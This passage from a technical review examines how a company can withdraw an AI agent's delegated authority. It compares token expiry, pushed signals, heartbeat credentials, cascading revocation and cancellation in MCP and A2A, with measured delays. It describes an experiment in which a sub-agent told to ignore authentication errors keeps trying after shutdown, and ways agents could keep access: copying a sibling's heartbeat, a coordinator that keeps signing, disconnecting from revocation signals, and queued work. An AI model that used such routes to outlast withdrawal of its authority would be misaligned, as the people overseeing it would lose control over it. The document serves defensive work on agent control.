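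If a revocation message never arrives, the token works until it expires and the delay is *d* + *L*. The service may not detect the failure, because it receives no messages both when the connection is broken and when there are no revocations to report. Regular test messages would reveal a broken connection.

CAEP also has a message for changes to the information in a token. The employer could use it to tell the supplier's shop that an employee's limit had fallen from €2,000 to €500, which would correct the copy the shop made when she connected the agent. However, the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for compatible products, and it covers only revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that break company rules. Two compatible products might therefore be unable to exchange a new spending limit.

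*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component that runs beside the agent, keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, and destroys them when it receives a revocation signal. Access tokens tied to those keys then fail at every service that checks for proof of possession, including services that receive no signals themselves. The signal still has to reach the agent's machine, so disconnecting that machine would prevent the keys from being destroyed.

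### Delays measured at Microsoft

Microsoft has used CAEP-based signals in Entra for several years under the name Continuous Access Evaluation. It aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Events that trigger a signal include deleting or disabling an account, changing a password and revoking a user's refresh tokens.

Insinuator measured how long four Microsoft services took to refuse requests after a revocation event. The testers triggered each event three times and sent a request every 10 seconds until the service refused one.

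| Service or event | Measured delay |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams | Mostly 10–40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft Graph | From a few seconds to several minutes for the same event |
| Microsoft's software rates a user as high-risk | Often 2–5 minutes, even at the faster services |
| A user leaves the permitted network | None |

Three measurements per event are too few for precise estimates, and the tests involved users' accounts rather than agents. But even the slowest results were far shorter than the hour or more that access could last if it ended only by expiry. The last row differs because the service holds a copy of the network rule and can check the sender's address itself, without waiting for a message.

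The system does much worse on coverage than on speed. Of the 740 Microsoft resources for which the testers obtained readable tokens, only 33 supported it. A program also has to request a token that responds to signals, and some of Microsoft's own programs don't. Other companies cannot connect their own services directly, so the purchasing agent's supplier could not join.

Microsoft has also used the signals to justify issuing longer-lived tokens. A token covered by the signals can last up to 28 hours, although Insinuator found such lifetimes at only 7 of the 33 resources. If a signal is lost, or no signal exists for what happened, the service takes longer to find out that authority has ended than it did with shorter-lived tokens.

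Services aren't notified quickly of some changes that affect an agent's authority. Microsoft says a change to a user's group membership can take up to a day to reach its services. If the employee moves to marketing and IT only changes her group, an agent that uses her permissions could keep buying until the next day. An administrator can prevent this by also revoking her sessions.

### One withdrawal under four methods

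Suppose the head of purchasing ends the agent's authority at 10:00 and IT records this with the issuer at 10:10, so *d* is ten minutes. Access tokens last an hour. The ordering system keeps introspection replies for five minutes. The issuer publishes status lists every 15 minutes, and the ordering system keeps each for 15 minutes after downloading it. Signals take one minute. In the last column, the ordering system loses contact with the issuer at 10:10.

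| Method | Revocation delay | Latest order | Latest order in an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | *d* + *L* = 70 minutes | 11:10 | 11:10 |
| Introspection | *d* + *C* = 15 minutes | 10:15 | 10:15 if the system refuses tokens it cannot check, otherwise 11:10 |
| Status list | *d* + *U* + *T* = 40 minutes | 10:40 | 10:25 if the system refuses tokens once its copy is out of date, otherwise up to 11:10 |
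| Pushed signal | *d* + *S* = 11 minutes | 10:11 | 11:10, or 14:10 the next day with a 28-hour token |

The ten minutes IT takes to tell the issuer make up two-thirds of the delay under introspection and nearly all of it under signals. A company that already uses either would shorten the delay more by telling the issuer sooner than by improving the protocol.

The outage column shows why a company might combine methods. A signal normally gives the fastest response, and a short token lifetime limits the damage if the signal doesn't arrive.

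### Heartbeat-bound credentials

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a system in which a service accepts an agent only while the agent can show recent proof that its parent, the agent that created it, is still running. Every few seconds, the parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, and sends it to its sub-agents. If the heartbeats stop, the sub-agents' credentials soon stop working, without anyone having to send the services a signal.

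Heartbeats are related to leases in distributed systems, which Gray and Cheriton described in 1989. A lease gives a computer a right for a limited time, such as relying on its copy of a file, and lapses unless the computer renews it. Systems such as Google's Chubby keep leases on a central group of servers, so checking a lease means contacting those servers. But a service needs only the parent's public key and a clock to check a heartbeat.

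**Deriving the keys.** Each agent has a secret identity key *sk* and a matching public key *pk*. It derives its other keys by a method that Bitcoin wallets use to generate many keys from one:

```
Parent's heartbeat keys:   (hsk, hpk) = HDDerive(sk, "heartbeat")
Parent's child-making key: cdk        = KDF(sk, "children")
Child's secret key:        sk_child   = HDDerive(cdk, id_child)
Child's binding:           b_child    = H(hpk || id_child)
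```

HDDerive and KDF each derive one key from another and cannot be reversed, so a child cannot work out its parent's keys. H produces a fingerprint of its input, and the two bars join two pieces of data. The binding, which goes into the child's credential, ties the child to one parent's heartbeats.

As a side effect, the parent can recalculate every child's secret key. A signature made with a child's key therefore doesn't prove that the child rather than its parent sent a request.

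**Signing a heartbeat.** The parent divides time into numbered intervals of length Δ, 10 seconds by default. At time *t*, the interval number *e* is *t*/Δ rounded down. The parent computes *m* = H(*hpk* || *e*) and signs *m* with its secret heartbeat key *hsk*. The heartbeat is about 168 bytes long, and all the children receive the same one.

**Checking a request.** The service sends the child a random number. The child signs that number together with the interval number and the heartbeat's signature, then sends everything back with its credential. The service makes four checks:

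1. The heartbeat is no more than *W*/Δ intervals old. *W* is the maximum heartbeat age, 30 seconds by default, so the limit is three intervals.
2. The parent's key produced the heartbeat's signature.
3. The binding in the credential matches this parent and this child.
4. The child's key produced the signature on the reply.

The service also needs to check the credential's signature, because anyone can calculate a binding from the parent's public key and the child's name, which are not secret. The printed algorithm omits the signature check, but the OAuth version includes it in ordinary token verification.

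The printed algorithm also has no rule against heartbeats with future interval numbers, though the software that Deochake tested rejects them. That rule is essential because a parent can tell its children to shut down by broadcasting a special heartbeat with the highest possible interval number, which the printed algorithm would treat as fresh practically forever.

The proposed way to cut off one child, which is for the parent to stop sending it heartbeats, is unreliable because the child can get a copy from a sibling. Its siblings receive the same heartbeat and include the signature in their own requests, and one of the proposed delivery methods even has agents forward heartbeats to each other. To cut off a single child reliably, the parent would have to put that child's name in the heartbeat, or the services would need a separate list of excluded children.

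### Why the delay has a limit

Suppose the parent stops signing at time *t*ᵣ. Its last heartbeat has interval number *e*ᵣ = ⌊*t*ᵣ/Δ⌋. At time *t*, the service's clock may be wrong by up to ε, so its reading *t*ᵥ is no earlier than *t* − ε.

The service accepts the last heartbeat only while

⌊*t*ᵥ/Δ⌋ − *e*ᵣ ≤ *W*/Δ.

Since *W* is a whole number of intervals, this means that *t*ᵥ < *e*ᵣΔ + *W* + Δ. The last interval began no later than *t*ᵣ, so *e*ᵣΔ ≤ *t*ᵣ, and therefore *t*ᵥ < *t*ᵣ + *W* + Δ. Allowing for the clock error gives

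***t* − *t*ᵣ < *W* + Δ + ε.**

With the default settings, the delay is at most 40 seconds (30 + 10) plus the clock error. For example, a clock that is 30 seconds behind raises the maximum to 70 seconds. A clock that is ahead shortens the delay but can lock out agents that still have authority.

The proof holds even if the service has no network connection to the issuer, as long as the service already has the parent's public key. It counts time from the moment the parent stops signing. The time needed to notice a problem and shut the parent down must be added, much like *d*.

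### The 90-fold improvement

Deochake reports that heartbeats shorten the delay 90-fold compared with OAuth. That figure compares one-hour tokens (3,600 seconds) with the default heartbeat settings (40 seconds). Compared with five-minute tokens, the improvement is 7.5-fold (300/40).

Those ratios compare worst cases. If the shutdown comes at a random moment, a one-hour token has an average of half an hour left, while a child with the newest heartbeat can continue for an average of 35 seconds. The improvement is then about 51-fold over one-hour tokens and about 4-fold over five-minute tokens.

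The paper also puts the delay for introspection at 15 to 60 minutes, but that is the lifetime of the token. A service that checks every request with the issuer would detect a recorded revocation sooner than one that relies on heartbeats. Microsoft's signals took about as long as heartbeats at the services where the signals worked best. The advantage of heartbeats is that they still work when a service cannot reach the issuer.

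An issuer could get the same 40-second limit by handing out 40-second tokens, which services can also check offline, but heartbeats make renewal less work. With 1,000 sub-agents, the issuer would have to create at least 25 new tokens a second, while the parent signs one heartbeat every ten seconds and sends everyone the same copy.

### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, five sub-agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made repeated calls to software tools, and Deochake then shut down their parent agent. The sub-agents made 175 more calls with one-hour OAuth tokens. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls over 11.9 seconds and none after that.

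The two counts are hard to compare directly. The OAuth count covers 44.7 seconds, after which the tokens still had almost an hour to run, so the true total would have been far higher. The heartbeat test used faster settings than the default, with a limit of 20 seconds. In both cases the sub-agents made about four calls a second. At that rate, the most they could do before losing access would be roughly as follows:

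| Credential | Longest delay | Calls after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 3,600 seconds | 14,400 |
| Five-minute token | 300 seconds | 1,200 |
| Heartbeats, default settings | 40 seconds | 160 |
| Heartbeats, settings in the experiment | 20 seconds | 80 |

Heartbeats greatly reduce the number of calls, but 160 calls could still include a large payment or a database deletion. For actions like these, adding South's limit on the number of operations would help.

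In another test, a sub-agent was told to ignore all authentication errors and keep working. When only guardrails (filters around the model's inputs and outputs) were in place, it made 20 calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, it kept trying, but the tools rejected all 10 attempts. This is good evidence for enforcing revocation outside the model, although an expired OAuth token would have stopped the sub-agent just as effectively.

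The measured delays mostly stayed within the calculated limits, for example 39.2 seconds against a limit of 40. A three-level test took 8.16 seconds against a limit of 8, but the excess may only reflect the gap between one attempt and the next. Heartbeats added only 0.71% to the running time over five typical tasks.

**False denials.** Heartbeats can get lost, and then a service refuses an agent that still has authority. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals with the default settings:

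| Heartbeats lost | Requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 1.24% |

The paper says refusal rates are low because a sub-agent is refused only after missing four heartbeats in a row. At 10% loss, however, the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, well below the simulated 0.15%. The rest probably comes from the start of each run, when a sub-agent that misses its first heartbeat has no older one to use. Adding those cases gives about 0.12% at 10% loss and 1.20% at 30%, fairly close to the simulated rates. If this is right, most of the refusals at 10% loss happened at start-up, and agents that had been running for a while would be refused less often than the table suggests.

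These rates assume that losses are independent. In a real outage, every heartbeat fails at once, and with the default settings all the sub-agents stop within about 40 seconds even though nobody has withdrawn them. Signing heartbeats in advance for three future intervals cut false denials at 10% loss from 0.15% to 0.01%. But a withdrawn sub-agent can also use those heartbeats, which raises the longest delay from 40 seconds to 70. Deochake says the parent can avoid this by changing its heartbeat key, but the new key then has to reach the services, which is impossible during the kind of outage the advance heartbeats were meant for.

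### A parent that keeps signing

The deepest hierarchy in the tests had 49 agents in four levels: a root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake shut down the root, the other 48 agents lost access within about 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit.

The printed algorithm doesn't explain this result, because under it the service checks only the direct parent's heartbeat. A worker's parent is a coordinator, and each coordinator has its own heartbeat key. If a coordinator keeps running after the root stops, it can continue signing heartbeats, and its workers will pass every check.

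Coordinators could follow a rule to stop signing once the root's heartbeats go stale. But a faulty or hijacked coordinator could ignore that rule, and even if all of them obeyed it, the delays would add up from level to level. The delays did not add up in the test, where the maximums at the three lower levels were 16.0, 16.0 and 15.4 seconds. Either the software checked every ancestor's heartbeat or the test stopped all the heartbeats together. The first explanation seems more likely because, according to the paper's section on limitations, the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the hierarchy.

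Checking every ancestor's heartbeat prevents a coordinator from extending its workers' access by continuing to sign, because it cannot forge the root's heartbeat. If a service checked only the direct parent, the workers would keep their access until their credentials expired. Deochake suggests a 24-hour lifetime for OAuth tokens that use heartbeats, so the delay could be far longer than with ordinary one-hour tokens. Which sub-agents should lose their authority along with a parent is a separate question.

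The root has nobody above it to stop it. Deochake acknowledges that if someone steals its heartbeat key, heartbeats give no protection until the services receive a replacement. The proposed defence is to keep the key in secure hardware. This prevents copying, but a withdrawn agent that is still running could request another signature unless something outside the agent controls when the hardware signs. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) therefore claims that the design limits the delay only under its assumptions about timing and keys.

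A heartbeat shows that a program with the right key was running a few seconds ago. Like a SPIFFE credential, it doesn't show that the person the program acts for still wants the work done. If the employee dies on a Friday evening, her agent can sign heartbeats all weekend, and every service will accept them as valid.

A company could tie heartbeats to the principal by keeping the root's key on a separate server that signs only while the staff directory lists the employee. If that server checked the directory every five minutes, the delay under the default settings would be 5 minutes and 40 seconds plus the time the company takes to update the directory, not counting clock error.

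## Which sub-agents lose authority when one delegation is withdrawn

When the company withdraws its purchasing agent's authority, the sub-agent that compares quotes should stop too. The budget checker, which also works for finance, should stop working for purchasing but continue for finance. If the company cuts off everything below the purchasing agent, finance loses its budget checker. If it cuts off only the purchasing agent, the quote-comparing sub-agent keeps running even though it no longer has anyone to work for.

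Database designers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when users began passing on their access to tables. Recent proposals for agents draw on their work.

### Recursive revocation in databases

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) described a solution for System R, a database that IBM was developing. The creator of a table could grant other users rights to it, such as reading or deleting rows, and could let them pass those rights on. Revoking a grant had to leave the database as if that grant had never happened. Any later grants that depended on it therefore disappeared too, so the method is called recursive or cascading revocation.

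A user who also had the right from someone else could keep it, but only if that other source did not depend on the revoked grant. Suppose Ann creates a table and grants Ben access, Ben grants it to Carl, and Carl grants it back to Ben. When Ann revokes her grant, Ben still seems to have access from Carl. If the system checked only whether Ben had another source, he and Carl could both keep access indefinitely through their grants to each other.

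System R detected such circles by recording the time of each grant. When a user lost one grant of a right, the system found the earliest grant of that right the user still held and removed every grant the user had made before then. Suppose Ann grants Ben a right at 10:00 and Ben grants it to Carl at 11:00. At noon Dora, who also holds the right, grants it to Ben. If Ann then revokes her grant, Ben keeps the right through Dora, but Carl loses it because Ann's grant was the only one Ben held at 11:00.

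Ronald Fagin corrected a flaw in this method in 1978. Suppose Ben repeats his grant to Carl at 13:00. System R kept only the earlier time for a repeated grant, so Carl would lose his access when Ann revoked her grant, even though Dora's grant supported Ben's 13:00 grant. Fagin's version records every grant separately, so Carl keeps his access.

Some later systems ignore the times to avoid long cascades, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Carl would then keep his access even without the second grant. Such a system needs another way to detect circles, such as following each chain back to the table's creator.

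Ann may not want Carl to keep the right because of Dora's grant. If she gave Ben the right specifically so that he could pass it to Carl, she would expect Carl to lose it when she revokes her grant. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label a grant. When Ann revokes a labelled grant, the system also removes the grants that Ben made under the same label, whatever other rights he has. A "purchasing" label and a "finance" label would separate the budget checker's two jobs in the same way.

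### Choosing how far a revocation reaches

In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by three yes-or-no choices, which gives eight types. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, summarise them:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the direct recipient loses the right | Global: everyone who received it through that recipient loses it too |
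| Dominance | Weak: the recipient keeps the same right from other people | Strong: the recipient also loses it from people whose own right depends on the revoker |
| Resilience | Delete: someone else can grant the right again | Negative: a standing ban blocks new grants until someone lifts it |

The right type of revocation depends on why the authority ended. If an employee moves to another job, Cramer and colleagues say it makes sense to keep the permissions he gave to others. If he abused his rights, it makes sense to remove those along with his own. Likewise, if a colleague takes over the purchasing work, the quote-comparing agent can keep working for him. But if an attacker had been controlling the purchasing agent, the company should not trust anything that agent set up.

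Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, added a revocation that doesn't cascade. With cascading revocation, a promotion could wipe out every permission the promoted person had granted, and someone would have to issue them all again. They also proposed bans that block a permission without deleting it, so that lifting the ban restores the permission and everything that depends on it. Such a ban is similar to marking a token "suspended" in a status list.

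Bans are harder to get right than deletions. Cramer and colleagues found that under Hagström's definitions, several bans could interact to give a user access even though every chain of grants to him passed through someone who had banned him. One cause was that a chain could count as independent support even when part of it was already blocked. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014) counts only active chains as independent support.

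Fixing the problem makes deciding who has access NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large system. Cramer and colleagues show that this difficulty goes away if the system limits the length of delegation chains or arranges its users in a strict hierarchy. A company could reasonably limit its agents' chains to three or four hand-offs.

### Tokens that agents narrow and pass on offline

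All these methods assume that one database holds a record of every grant. Macaroons, the token format in which each holder can add restrictions that nobody can remove, need no such record. They use a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that only someone with the right key can compute. The ordering system starts with a secret key *k*, and each fingerprint becomes the key for the next one:

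```
s0 = MAC(k,  "token 481")
s1 = MAC(s0, "orders up to €5,000")
s2 = MAC(s1, "read prices only")
```

The purchasing agent receives *s1* and the text of the token, which includes the first restriction. To make a weaker token for the quote comparer, it adds the second restriction to the text, computes *s2*, and passes on the new text and *s2* but not *s1*. The quote comparer can add further restrictions, but it cannot remove the second one, because it cannot work out *s1* from *s2*. When the quote comparer sends a request, the ordering system recomputes the fingerprints from *k* and checks that the last one matches the one sent with the request.

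The purchasing agent can do this without contacting anyone. That is convenient for an agent that creates a hundred sub-agents in a minute, but the ordering system has no record of which tokens exist. MDWiki's *Macaroons (computer science)* gives two ways to cancel them. The ordering system can stop accepting the key *k*, which cancels every token made from it, or it can keep a list of cancelled tokens.

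The ordering system always computes *s1* before *s2*, so if *s1* is on the list, the system will refuse the quote comparer's token and any other token that the purchasing agent made from its own, including tokens that nobody knows about. Cancelling only *s2* is less useful while the purchasing agent is still running, because that agent can make the quote comparer another token with a slightly different restriction.

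A service that checks a revocation list depends on records outside the token. For that reason, the documentation for Biscuit, a similar format that services can check with public information, lists revocation as a non-goal. UCAN, another format for passing on permissions, lets anyone who issued a delegation in a chain revoke that delegation. Its revocations are permanent, so services can copy and merge their lists in any order. Someone who revokes a delegation by mistake has to issue a new one.

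In some products, including Ory's, revoking a parent key prevents anyone from deriving new tokens from it, but existing tokens work until they expire. Ory's *Token derivation security* presents this as an advantage because one revocation cannot suddenly end thousands of sessions. When an agent's key is revoked, however, its sub-agents can keep using their access for up to one token lifetime.

Macaroons also allow a restriction that only a third party can satisfy. The company could add the condition "the purchasing department still authorises this" before giving the agent its token. Every request would then need a proof from the company's own server, valid for perhaps five minutes. The condition carries over to every token the agent makes from its own, so when the server stops issuing proofs, all of these tokens stop working within five minutes.

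### Putting a switch between the agent and the resource

A company can also give the agent access to the supplier's shop through an intermediary, a small program that holds the shop credential and forwards the agent's requests. In security research, a capability is a credential that both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. The agent holds a capability for the intermediary but not for the shop, so the company can revoke the agent's access by switching the intermediary off.

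If the agent has passed its capability on, the sub-agents' requests go through the same intermediary and fail too, so the company doesn't have to find those sub-agents. To cut them off separately, the company needs an intermediary for each delegation. Griffiths and Wade describe a related scheme by David Redell, in which each grant is a copy of exactly one earlier capability. The copies form a tree, and revoking one also revokes every copy below it. The budget checker would hold two capabilities from separate trees, and only the purchasing one would stop working.

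The drawback is that every request depends on the intermediary, so if it fails, agents that still have authority stop as well. The intermediary also gives no protection if an agent can obtain the real credential, which is a good reason to keep that credential out of the agent's configuration files.

### VERA and the paths that remain

Many agent systems keep no separate token or capability for each delegation. They record that an agent exists and may work, so when one parent withdraws its delegation, they have to determine whether the agent still has authority from another. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) represents this as a graph in which each agent is a point and each delegation is an arrow from parent to child. The graph starts from one or more roots, the parties whose authority needs no further support.

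Suppose the company is the root, A is the purchasing agent, B is a finance agent, C is the budget checker and D is a sub-agent that C created to read invoices:

```
root → A → C → D
root → B → C
```

An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root. If *G* is the graph and *reach*(*G*) is the set of agents that such paths lead to, then withdrawing a delegation *e* should remove exactly these agents:

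***T*(*e*) = *reach*(*G*) \ *reach*(*G* \ {*e*})**

The backslash means "without", so the formula gives the agents that had authority before the withdrawal but not after it. An agent is in *T*(*e*) only if every path to it used *e*, because any other path would still give it authority. A program can find *T*(*e*) by searching the graph twice, once with *e* and once without it.

The obvious shortcut is a tree cascade, which removes the child and everything below it. It gives the right answer when every agent has one parent, but not here:

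| Withdrawn delegation | Agents that should lose authority | Agents a tree cascade removes |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | None | C, D |
| root → A | A | A, C, D |
| C → D | D | D |
| A → C and B → C | C, D | C, D |

If A withdraws only its delegation to C, no agent should lose authority, because C and D still have a path from A through B. The cascade revokes their authority anyway, an error Liu and colleagues call over-revocation.

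**Under-revocation** leaves agents with authority they should have lost. It typically happens when a delegation chain crosses from one organisation to another. Suppose the only path is root → A → C → D, and D runs at the supplier. Withdrawing A → C should remove both C and D, but if the company's software searches only its own records, it will remove C and miss D. OAuth's revocation request has this limit because the issuer that receives it may have no record of what another company issued later.

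In the last row of the table, the possible mistake is less obvious. Withdrawing either A → C or B → C alone removes nobody. If purchasing and finance withdraw at once and the software works out each withdrawal from the original graph, it will combine two empty results and wrongly let C and D continue. The correct method removes both arrows before searching. Handling the withdrawals one after the other also works if the software updates the graph in between.

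Liu and colleagues withdrew two to four delegations at once in 200 random graphs. In about 21% of cases, combining the results of withdrawing each delegation separately missed at least one agent that lost authority. Random graphs don't show how often companies would make this mistake, but it would most likely happen in serious situations, such as cleaning up after an attack.

### How VERA performed

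The main test used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which gave 500 traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent, and in 8, agents from different organisations shared a sub-agent.

They then withdrew delegations one at a time. In all 320 cases where the sub-agent still had another parent, VERA preserved its authority and a tree cascade removed it. Over a larger set of 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7%, and a cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49.0%.

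The 320 cases probably include only 16 different ones, because the runs were deterministic repeats. VERA is also scored against its own definition of the right answer, which is that any agent with another delegation path keeps its authority, so the result shows that the software computes that definition correctly. The simpler methods' poor results on fairly ordinary workflows are more informative, though Liu and colleagues designed those workflows themselves.

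The paper also examines the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. Of the 47 graphs extracted from that code, 31 contain a step with more than one parent. These graphs show how control moves through a program, and authority may not move the same way.

VERA also lets a service check a revocation without asking a central server. The parent's organisation signs each delegation, and the child's organisation signs a complete list of the delegations the child has accepted. Whoever announces a revocation has to supply these lists for the agents that lose authority and a working path for each agent that keeps it. Without the lists, purchasing could hide finance's delegation and make it look as if the budget checker had lost all its support. The software rejected all 40 forgeries of this kind. Checking a proof for 2,000 agents took just under half a second, and a service does this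 once per revocation, not for every request.

### Where the any-path rule gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that any one surviving path is enough for an agent to keep its authority. If a payment needs approval from both purchasing and finance, the agent that makes it should stop when either withdraws, but the formula would let it continue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rules requiring every parent, or a minimum number of them, need a different formula.

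If the company draws a single graph of which agents may work, the budget checker stays authorized through finance and keeps its access to purchasing's accounts. VERA avoids this by recording the resource and action with each delegation, which lets the company search a separate graph for each permission. The budget checker then has no remaining path to purchasing's accounts but still has one to finance's.

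Even separate graphs don't record the reason for a delegation. Suppose the budget checker created its invoice reader in March for purchasing work, and finance gave the budget checker the same permission in June. When purchasing withdraws its delegation, VERA lets the invoice reader continue because it still has a path through finance. System R would revoke the invoice reader's authority because finance hadn't authorised anything in March. System R's older rule seems better here, since finance never asked for an invoice reader and may not know it exists. Labelling each delegation with the job it serves would be better still.

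VERA also relies on other systems to deliver revocations. If a notice arrives late or an attacker suppresses it, the service will calculate correctly but from an outdated graph. Heartbeats would limit the delay, but they tie each child to a single parent, so the budget checker would need one credential from purchasing and another from finance. VERA also does not solve the problem of an organisation that signs conflicting records.

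### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

To apply any of these rules, a company has to keep the right records. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show in *ResidualAuth* that a complete and correct list of current permissions may not be enough.

A list of current permissions is not enough to determine which sub-agents should lose authority when a delegation is withdrawn. An organisation might authorise a manager agent, which then authorises a second agent to export data. If the organisation revokes the manager's authority, the export should fail. But if the organisation had also authorised the second agent directly, the export should go ahead, even though both agents would have had the same permissions in either case.

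The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of agents. If the root authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and so on up to agent *N*, the root or any agent may also have directly authorised agents further down the chain. These shortcuts don't change anyone's current permissions, because every agent already has access through the chain, but after a revocation a shortcut may be the only path left. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, so the number of different histories that share the same list of permissions is at least 2 to that power. With ten agents, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

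Storing the difference takes little space, since 45 yes-or-no facts fit in six bytes. A system that keeps only the current permissions loses those facts and cannot compute them later. A company could store less by allowing each agent only one parent for each permission, but the budget checker could then no longer hold the same permission from two departments.

### Language models as record-keepers

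An agent that manages sub-agents might keep track of their authority in its own notes. Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same current permissions and the same revocation but needed opposite answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

| What the model received | Model | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| A short extract of the events | Four open-weight models | 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 |
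| The extract and a trusted "allow" or "deny" | The same four | 16, 16, 16 and 15 of 16 |
| A short extract | GPT-5.6 | 0 of 32 |
| The full history | GPT-5.6 | 30 of 32 |
| An exact record of the grants | Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 | 94 and 88 of 96 |
| The full history | Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 | 90 and 86 of 96 |
| The model's own notes | Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 | 57 and 61 of 96 |

GPT-5.6's score of zero doesn't measure its reasoning, because the two cases in each pair had identical extracts. When given the full history, it nearly always answered correctly. The high scores with a trusted decision don't measure reasoning either, because the models only had to repeat the answer they received.

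The last row is the most relevant to working agents. The models read events in batches of eight and updated their notes after each batch, without knowing which revocation would come. An exact record would always have fit within the length limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the errors. In one set of tests, Gemma's notes kept sub-agents' grants but left out parent grants on which they depended. In another, its notes were good enough in 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

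Newer models may keep better notes, but a company has little reason to depend on them when an ordinary database can keep the record. In a further test, Qwen could propose actions, and in half the runs a separate program checked each proposal against a trusted record. Qwen made eight unauthorised attempts with the check and eight without it, so the check didn't improve its judgement. The program blocked all eight attempts in the runs it checked, while all eight in the other runs went through.

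### Restricting sub-agents before revocation

Sometimes a company suspects a problem with an agent but isn't ready to revoke its authority. For example, the purchasing agent may have read a supplier's quote containing hidden instructions, and someone needs an hour to check whether it followed them. During that hour, its sub-agents still hold valid credentials and may be acting on bad instructions.

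Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose limiting what the sub-agents can do during that hour while leaving their credentials alone. They distinguish between the authority that an agent received through a particular chain, *D*, and the part of it that the agent may use at time *t*:

***E*(*t*) = *D* ∩ *C*(*t*) ∩ *K*(*t*)**

*C*(*t*) is what the affected branch of the work may currently do, which can range from everything to a "jail" mode that allows only a few harmless actions. *K*(*t*) is what company policy permits, given the reported condition of the agent and the agents above it. Because the formula takes the overlap, a report can reduce or restore an agent's authority but never extend it beyond *D*.

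In their example, a user delegates to A, A to B, and B to C, which is allowed to read and write a file. If a monitoring system reports a problem with A, policy might let C keep reading the file but not write to it. C's writes also fail if the report on A is missing or too old. The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be to let the quote comparer read prices but not pass anything to the ordering system.

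Warnings can also pass from a sub-agent to the agent that delegated to it. If the quote comparer reads something malicious, the system can restrict what the purchasing agent does with that quote without restricting its other orders.

This approach also works for the budget checker, because every request has to identify the chain of delegation behind it. A warning about the purchasing agent affects the requests that the budget checker makes for purchasing, but not those it makes for finance. The budget checker can't cite finance's delegation to get around the restriction, because trusted records determine which chain applies.

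Khan and Syed give rules and worked examples but no experiments, so it isn't known how often the restrictions would stop an attack or interrupt legitimate work. They accept that an ordinary policy system could make the same decisions if it received the condition of every agent in the chain. The restrictions depend on a monitoring system, which they leave to others. If it misses the malicious quote, no agent is restricted, and if it goes offline, the sub-agents can't take actions that depend on its reports. A restriction also takes effect only at an agent's next request, so it cannot cancel an action already in progress.

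## Work already under way when authority is withdrawn

On Monday the purchasing agent asks the main supplier's shop to reserve laboratory gloves for the following week. The shop sets the stock aside and queues a message that will confirm the order the following Monday. On Wednesday the company withdraws the agent's authority, and IT successfully cancels the agent's task, revokes its tokens and stops its process. The following Monday the shop still processes the queued message, and the company has bought the gloves.

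Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a similar case. Before shutdown, an agent's work creates a queued message and a reservation at a provider. A remote worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase after cancellation, revocation and shutdown, because the queue had already accepted the message.

| What IT observes | What it establishes | What could still place an order |
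|---|---|---|
| The shop acknowledges the cancellation | The shop received the request and may have tried to act on it | Work the shop had already started or passed on |
| The issuer confirms that it has revoked the token | Services that check with the issuer will refuse that token | Orders the shop accepted earlier, and other credentials obtained with the token |
| The agent's process has exited | One program has stopped running | Anything that program had handed to a queue, a schedule or a sub-agent |

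None of these observations covers the shop's queue, so even together they don't prove that the order won't go through. A shorter token lifetime wouldn't have helped, because the shop checked the token on Monday and doesn't check it again. Even stopping the agent's own run can be unreliable. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that each of six widely used open-source agent frameworks had at least one built-in stop control that could leave work running.

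IT could search the queues and delete whatever it finds, but some of the work may not exist yet. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents in which one agent's faulty output had spread to others. When the alert came, 76 harmful actions could still be prevented. Agents had issued only one of them, and the other 75 would have come from steps that hadn't run yet. Those agents were faulty and nobody had withdrawn their authority, but if an agent's authority is withdrawn, its sub-agents could produce new orders in the same way.

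### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. In both protocols, cancellation is a request that the other side may be unable to carry out.

A program normally cancels an ordinary Model Context Protocol (MCP) request by sending the server a notice or closing the connection. According to the protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the server should then stop, but it may ignore a notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished or cannot cancel the work. The notice may also arrive after the server has finished and replied. In that case the program should ignore the reply, even though it may be the only message showing that the work was completed.

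A timeout has much the same result. If no answer arrives in time, the sender should cancel the request and stop waiting, so an order logged as "timed out" may have succeeded.

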